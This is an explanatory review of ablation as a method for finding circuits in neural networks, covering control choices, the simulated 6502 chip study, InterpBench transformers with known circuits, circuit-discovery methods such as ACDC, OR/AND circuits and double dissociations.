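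Whole MLP blocks are probably the main reason for the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 units, including 14 MLP blocks, half of the model's total. A model without half of its MLP blocks is likely to fail at almost any task. The three shared attention heads also seemed to have general roles. One sent most of its attention to the start-of-text marker.

The large share of MLP blocks in these circuits is also a problem for the random control. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, but MLP blocks make up over 90% of the units in its integrated-gradients circuits. A circuit of typical consistency would contain about 19 MLP blocks, which leaves only about seven outside the circuit, too few for a control with the same number of blocks.

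Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own neurons did nearly 30 points more damage than ablating another task's. The other tasks' circuits are a demanding control because they come from the same method, although differences in circuit size could affect the gap. One exception was indirect object identification, where ablating the neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

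The neuron circuits also included only about 4% of the units that attribution selected for a typical example. They identify neurons that a task relies on but come far from fully explaining how the model performs it. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, which are learned combinations of neurons, were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

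### Choosing the controls

All four papers compare chosen units with random ones, but using the same number of each is a fair comparison only if the units are of the same kind. One MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons, so a random set of heads would be a poor control for a set of blocks. The random units should also come from the same step of the block as the chosen ones, since zeroing a few down-projection neurons can do far more damage than zeroing neurons in earlier steps.

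The reversal in Llama-3.1-70B is a strong reason to match controls by layer as well. If a set takes up most of the heads or neurons in a layer, too few may be left for a control. An alternative is then to compare the top-ranked half of each layer with the bottom half.

One control for activation size would be to ablate random neurons from the same layers with similarly large outputs. If this does as much damage as ablating the chosen neurons, the ranking provides no information beyond activation size.

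Tests on other tasks should include ordinary text, because a model that can no longer write will fail every benchmark. The tasks should also differ in format. In three of the six tasks that Li and Subramani used, the model has to give the letter of the right option, and the attribution scores for those tasks come from comparing prompts that differ only in the order of the options. The resulting circuits may therefore reflect how the model chooses a letter more than what it knows about science.

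Finally, the data used to rank units should be separate from the data used to measure damage, or the ranking may fit quirks of particular examples. Li and Subramani used separate examples for the two steps. The grammar researchers held out half of their sentence pairs, but a computer program had generated both halves in the same way. Pinier and colleagues calculated patching scores on puzzles without answer options and measured damage on multiple-choice puzzles, so they tested those scores in a different format. They calculated the repetition and novelty scores on the same puzzles they used to measure damage, but the risk is smaller there because those scores depend on where a head attends, not on whether the model answers correctly. Qin and colleagues chose neurons using one short passage, and zeroing them caused a collapse on two large collections of text. Overfitting is therefore an unlikely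 explanation for the collapse, but the result doesn't show whether the neurons have a function or are just very large.

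## Ablation tested on systems whose workings are known

On systems that people designed, such as a microprocessor running video games or a small transformer trained to contain a known circuit, researchers can check whether the units that ablation picks out have the function they seem to have. They can't check this in a trained language model, because no one knows in detail how one works. On the microprocessor, ablation found parts that each game needed but was a poor guide to what those parts did. In the transformers, it separated the circuit from everything else well or badly, depending on the values used to replace the units' outputs.

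### Three games on a simulated chip

The MOS 6502 is a processor from early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers understand it at every level, from single transistors (electronic switches) to the circuits that do arithmetic. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a simulation of the chip accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They forced each of its 3,510 transistors to stay on, one transistor per test, and counted a game as failed if the system never drew its first frame.

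| Games that failed | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Forcing a transistor on is a choice of replacement value, and that choice affects the counts. A transistor that is already on whenever it matters would look unnecessary in this test, even if forcing it off would stop every game.

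The 186 transistors in the second row each seem to serve a particular game. If forcing one of them on stops only Donkey Kong, then Donkey Kong cannot draw its first frame unless that transistor works normally. But running Donkey Kong is not the transistor's function, because each game is a program stored in memory, and the transistors form general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that any program can use.

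Suppose a transistor helps the chip to subtract, and only Donkey Kong subtracts before its first frame. Forcing the transistor on would stop only Donkey Kong. But a fourth game that subtracts early would fail too, and Space Invaders might fail a minute later. Testing more games can only shrink the set of transistors that seem specific to Donkey Kong and the set of 1,565 that seem to do nothing, because a transistor in either set might make a new game fail.

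Looking at when the transistors were active did not reveal their function either. The activity of a few depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five shown as examples had no direct role in setting brightness. They suspect the link reflects differences between stages of the game. Class selectivity in a neural network could mislead in the same way.

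### Does the chip resemble a neural network?

One objection is that the chip has very little redundancy. Ablating any one of nearly half its transistors stopped every game, whereas ablating one unit of a trained network often does almost nothing. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains are far more redundant and robust than the processor. Single ablations make many general-purpose parts of the chip look important, but in a redundant network they are more likely to miss many useful parts.

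A stronger objection is that a network learns its structure from its tasks, so training could devote a unit to a single task. The chip's designers built it to run any program, so it could not have contained a transistor just for Donkey Kong. The chip therefore shows that ablation can make a general-purpose part look specialised, but not that specialised units are rare in networks. Similarly, the feature maps VGG-16 needed most to recognise ski resorts matched things found in many scenes.

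The choice of tasks and units also made the experiment harder to interpret. Jonas and Kording say the results would have meant more if the processor had repeated one arithmetic operation instead of starting a game. Single transistors are smaller than the parts engineers use to explain a chip, such as registers, which store numbers. Ablating the whole graphics chip would have separated broad functions, though the authors deny that this amounts to understanding.

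Brown (2014) had made a similar point with a thought experiment in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with display problems all have damage to the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how it produces a picture. For brains, even finding the right parts is difficult. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that no one knows whether the brain divides into a hierarchy of modules as the processor does.

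### Transformers with a known circuit

Transformers with known circuits more closely resemble the networks that researchers want to understand. Tracr, a tool introduced by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), converts a short, readable program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known from the start. However, most of the weights and activations in these transformers are zero, unlike in networks that learn from data.

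For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits while learning weights more like those of ordinary models. They took 85 of the circuits from Tracr programs and based the other on the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small. They combined ordinary training on the task with two kinds of intervention.

1. Match each part of the known circuit to an attention head or MLP block in the new transformer. Replace that part's output with its value on another input, in both the known circuit and the transformer, and train the transformer to give the same answer as the circuit.
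2. Replace the output of a component outside the circuit in the same way, and train the transformer to keep giving the right answer.

Components outside the intended circuit affected the output when the researchers left out the second step. When they included it, replacing single components with resampled values separated the circuit from the rest almost perfectly. In 11 of the 16 models they studied most closely, replacing any circuit component changed essentially every answer. In all 16, replacing a component outside the circuit changed no more than 9% of answers.

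This is weak evidence that resampling works in ordinary networks, because the training directly rewarded that result. Mean and zero ablation are a better test, since the training didn't use them. The table gives the share of answers that changed when the researchers ablated one component. For components outside the circuit, it gives the largest effect.

| Task | Component | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
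|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviating words | In the circuit | 100% | 79% | 62% |
| | Outside it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of opening minus closing tokens | In the circuit | 71–99% | 61–76% | 82–98% |
| | Outside it | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Detecting spam keywords | In the circuit | 100% | 22% | 0% |
| | Outside it | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Mean ablation still identified the circuits. Zero ablation failed badly on some tasks. For spam detection, only ablating components outside the circuit had any effect, which is the reverse of the right answer. Gupta and colleagues note that a component outside the circuit may still add a constant amount that the model needs, which zero ablation removes. They also accept that the result may mean the intended circuits are not entirely correct.

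Even resampling missed part of one known circuit. In a model that copies its input, the effects of the circuit's components ranged from 0% to 100%, so at least one of them had no measurable effect.

### The right circuit can fail a sufficiency test

Gupta and colleagues also ablated everything outside the known circuit at once. If the circuit is sufficient, accuracy should stay near 100%. Mean ablation left accuracy between 63% and 100% on the 14 classification tasks, with a median of about 90%. Zero ablation left it between 53% and 100%. Mean-ablating the same components one at a time had almost no effect, so the damage came from ablating many of them together.

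The researchers attribute this kind of damage to activations unlike any the model normally produces. But they replaced only one outside component at a time when training these 16 models, so the components could also have learned to back one another up. For most of the later models, they replaced a random half of the outside components together to discourage such backups.

The results also depended on how much error was allowed. One model computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, and its output counted as correct only if it was within 0.05 of the original. Under mean ablation, accuracy was zero with that tolerance, 84% with a tolerance of 0.25, and 99% with a tolerance of 0.5. However, a tolerance of 0.5 is too loose to be informative, because a model that always output 0.5 would be counted as correct for every fraction.

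### How well automated methods recover the circuit

ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) finds circuits by cumulative ablation. It works backwards from the output, replacing the value each connection carries and leaving the connection ablated if the output changes by less than a set threshold. Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with four other methods by how reliably each ranked circuit connections above the rest. If one model's score is drawn at random for each method, ACDC scores higher than edge attribution patching, which uses a single gradient, about 91% of the time. ACDC did not differ significantly from the version of edge attribution patching that uses integrated gradients (p = 0.10).

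The poor result for edge attribution patching may not carry over to ordinary networks. The method needs usable gradients to work well, and the researchers found very small gradients in their models, possibly because of the training. On MIB, which includes ordinary language models, the method was one of the two best attribution methods. This weakens the researchers' argument that a method that fails on such simple models will also fail on large ones.

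*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer methods on 16 models from an extended version of the benchmark. The first learns, separately for each model, which connections can take their values from an altered input without changing the output. In the median model, it ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it 95.0% of the time. The second learns from known circuits in different models, and its median was 94.6%. The paper describes both as competitive with the older methods.

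A ranking this good can still produce a circuit with many wrong connections. The median model in this test had 262 connections, and the median circuit had about 18. If a method found all 18 but also included 5% of the other 244, it would add about 12 wrong ones.

The benchmark is also less varied than its 86 models suggest. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 models from their test because each had the same circuit as one of eight others. Mueller and colleagues also describe the tasks as relatively simple, since people designed the circuits by hand.

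Resampling separates circuit components from the rest much less clearly in GPT-2 small than in the benchmark models. In the benchmark's version of indirect object identification, resampling a circuit component changed 48–100% of answers, while resampling any other component changed at most 0.1%. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small, using the circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. Resampling a component in that circuit changed 2.8% of answers on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, and some outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. (They left out the first MLP block, which Wang and colleagues had not studied and whose resampling changed 99.9% of answers.) The real circuit may be more redundant, or the published one may be incomplete, but this comparison can't show which because the correct circuit for GPT-2 small isn't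 known.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that many published circuits fail strict tests of necessity and sufficiency. In InterpBench, some circuits that the researchers had built in also failed, so such a failure may not mean that a circuit is wrong.

### OR and AND circuits

Some limits of ablation are logical and would remain even with a perfect replacement value. OR and AND gates with two units are enough to show them. The table also includes a circuit in which each unit contributes 0.5.

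| | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance with both units on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Performance with one unit on | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Performance with neither on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from ablating one unit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gain from restoring one unit when both are off | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of each unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An experimenter who only ablates single units will miss the OR circuit, because either unit is sufficient on its own. Only restoring single units will miss the AND circuit, which needs both units. The Shapley value detects the units in all three circuits but can't distinguish the circuits from one another.

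ACDC will find only one of the two connections in an OR circuit. It ablates the first connection without harm and leaves it off, so the second becomes necessary and stays in the circuit. Testing them in the opposite order would keep the other connection, so two runs can return different circuits for the same model, and each will look sufficient.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this asymmetry to classify connections. They search for connections once by replacing values in a normal run and once by restoring normal values in an altered run. They label a connection AND if only the first search finds it, OR if only the second does, and ADDER (the sum in the table) if both do. The labels are reliable only if the two searches are equally strict, so the researchers keep the same number of connections in each.

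The labels were checked in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND connections, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For ADDER connections, removing two did much more. Removing one OR connection had little effect, but the method chose OR connections partly on that basis. The comparison between one removal and two is better evidence, because neither search used it. OR connections usually came from heads with the same role, and AND connections from heads with different roles. The combined circuits were more complete than ordinary ones but reproduced the model's answers about equally well, so a test of sufficiency alone would show little benefit.

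### Causes that single ablations miss

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) connects these problems to an older debate in philosophy. Ablation relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Three cases pose problems for this idea.

- In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without either rock, so by this test neither broke it. This is the OR circuit.
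- In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Backup heads are the equivalent in a network.
- Causal dependence may also fail to carry through a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking. But the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

A unit can affect a later unit that matters even though ablating the first unit leaves the output unchanged. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. A published circuit included a feature for "next item in a sequence" but did not show what produced it. When he measured effects on that feature instead of on the model's answer, he found earlier features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

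He recommends using more varied test data, ablating groups of units, and activating units that are normally off as well as ablating those that are on. Ablating known units and searching again can reveal backups, but if the behavior is overdetermined, the search may find no first unit to ablate.

It is unclear how often simultaneous overdetermination happens in practice. Mueller wrote in 2024 that no one had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and noted that several causes usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. The four critical neurons that Qin and colleagues later found in Llama-3.2-1B are close to an example, although very large activations could explain that result.

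Mueller also proposed building toy models that contain overdetermination and preemption, to test methods for finding them. InterpBench's training discourages both by penalising influence from outside the circuit, so good results on its models are little evidence that a method can find redundant units.

### What a double dissociation adds

Suppose ablating set A lowers accuracy on task 1 by 40 points and leaves task 2 unchanged. Task 1 may depend specifically on A, or it may just be more fragile. If ablating a different set, B, lowers accuracy on task 2 but not on task 1, a difference in fragility can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It shows that the two tasks depend differently on the two sets, which a comparison with random sets on one task can't show.

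Ablation may identify one set of units that only the first task needs and another that only the second task needs. This does not show that the tasks use separate mechanisms, or that either set's function is to perform a task. For example, a chip might run two programs that both add numbers, but only program 1 shifts digits and only program 2 compares numbers.

| Circuit ablated | Program 1 | Program 2 |
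|---|---|---|
| Shifter | Fails | Runs |
| Comparator | Runs | Fails |
| Adder | Fails | Fails |

The first two rows show a double dissociation, but both programs depend on the same adder, and the shifter's function is no more specific to program 1 than a transistor's is to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording could find the same pattern among their 186 single-game transistors by pairing any whose removal stops only Donkey Kong with any whose removal stops only Space Invaders.

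The absence of a double dissociation is also weak evidence that two tasks share a mechanism. Each task may have its own main units and backups, in which case ablating the main units for either task would harm neither.

To test what the shifter does, an experimenter needs to choose programs by the operations they use. If ablating the shifter stops a new program that shifts but not one that only adds, "shifting" describes its function better than "program 1" does. In a network, an experimenter can likewise state what a set of units is supposed to compute, predict which new tasks need that computation, and then measure how ablating the units affects those tasks and similar ones that don't need it.
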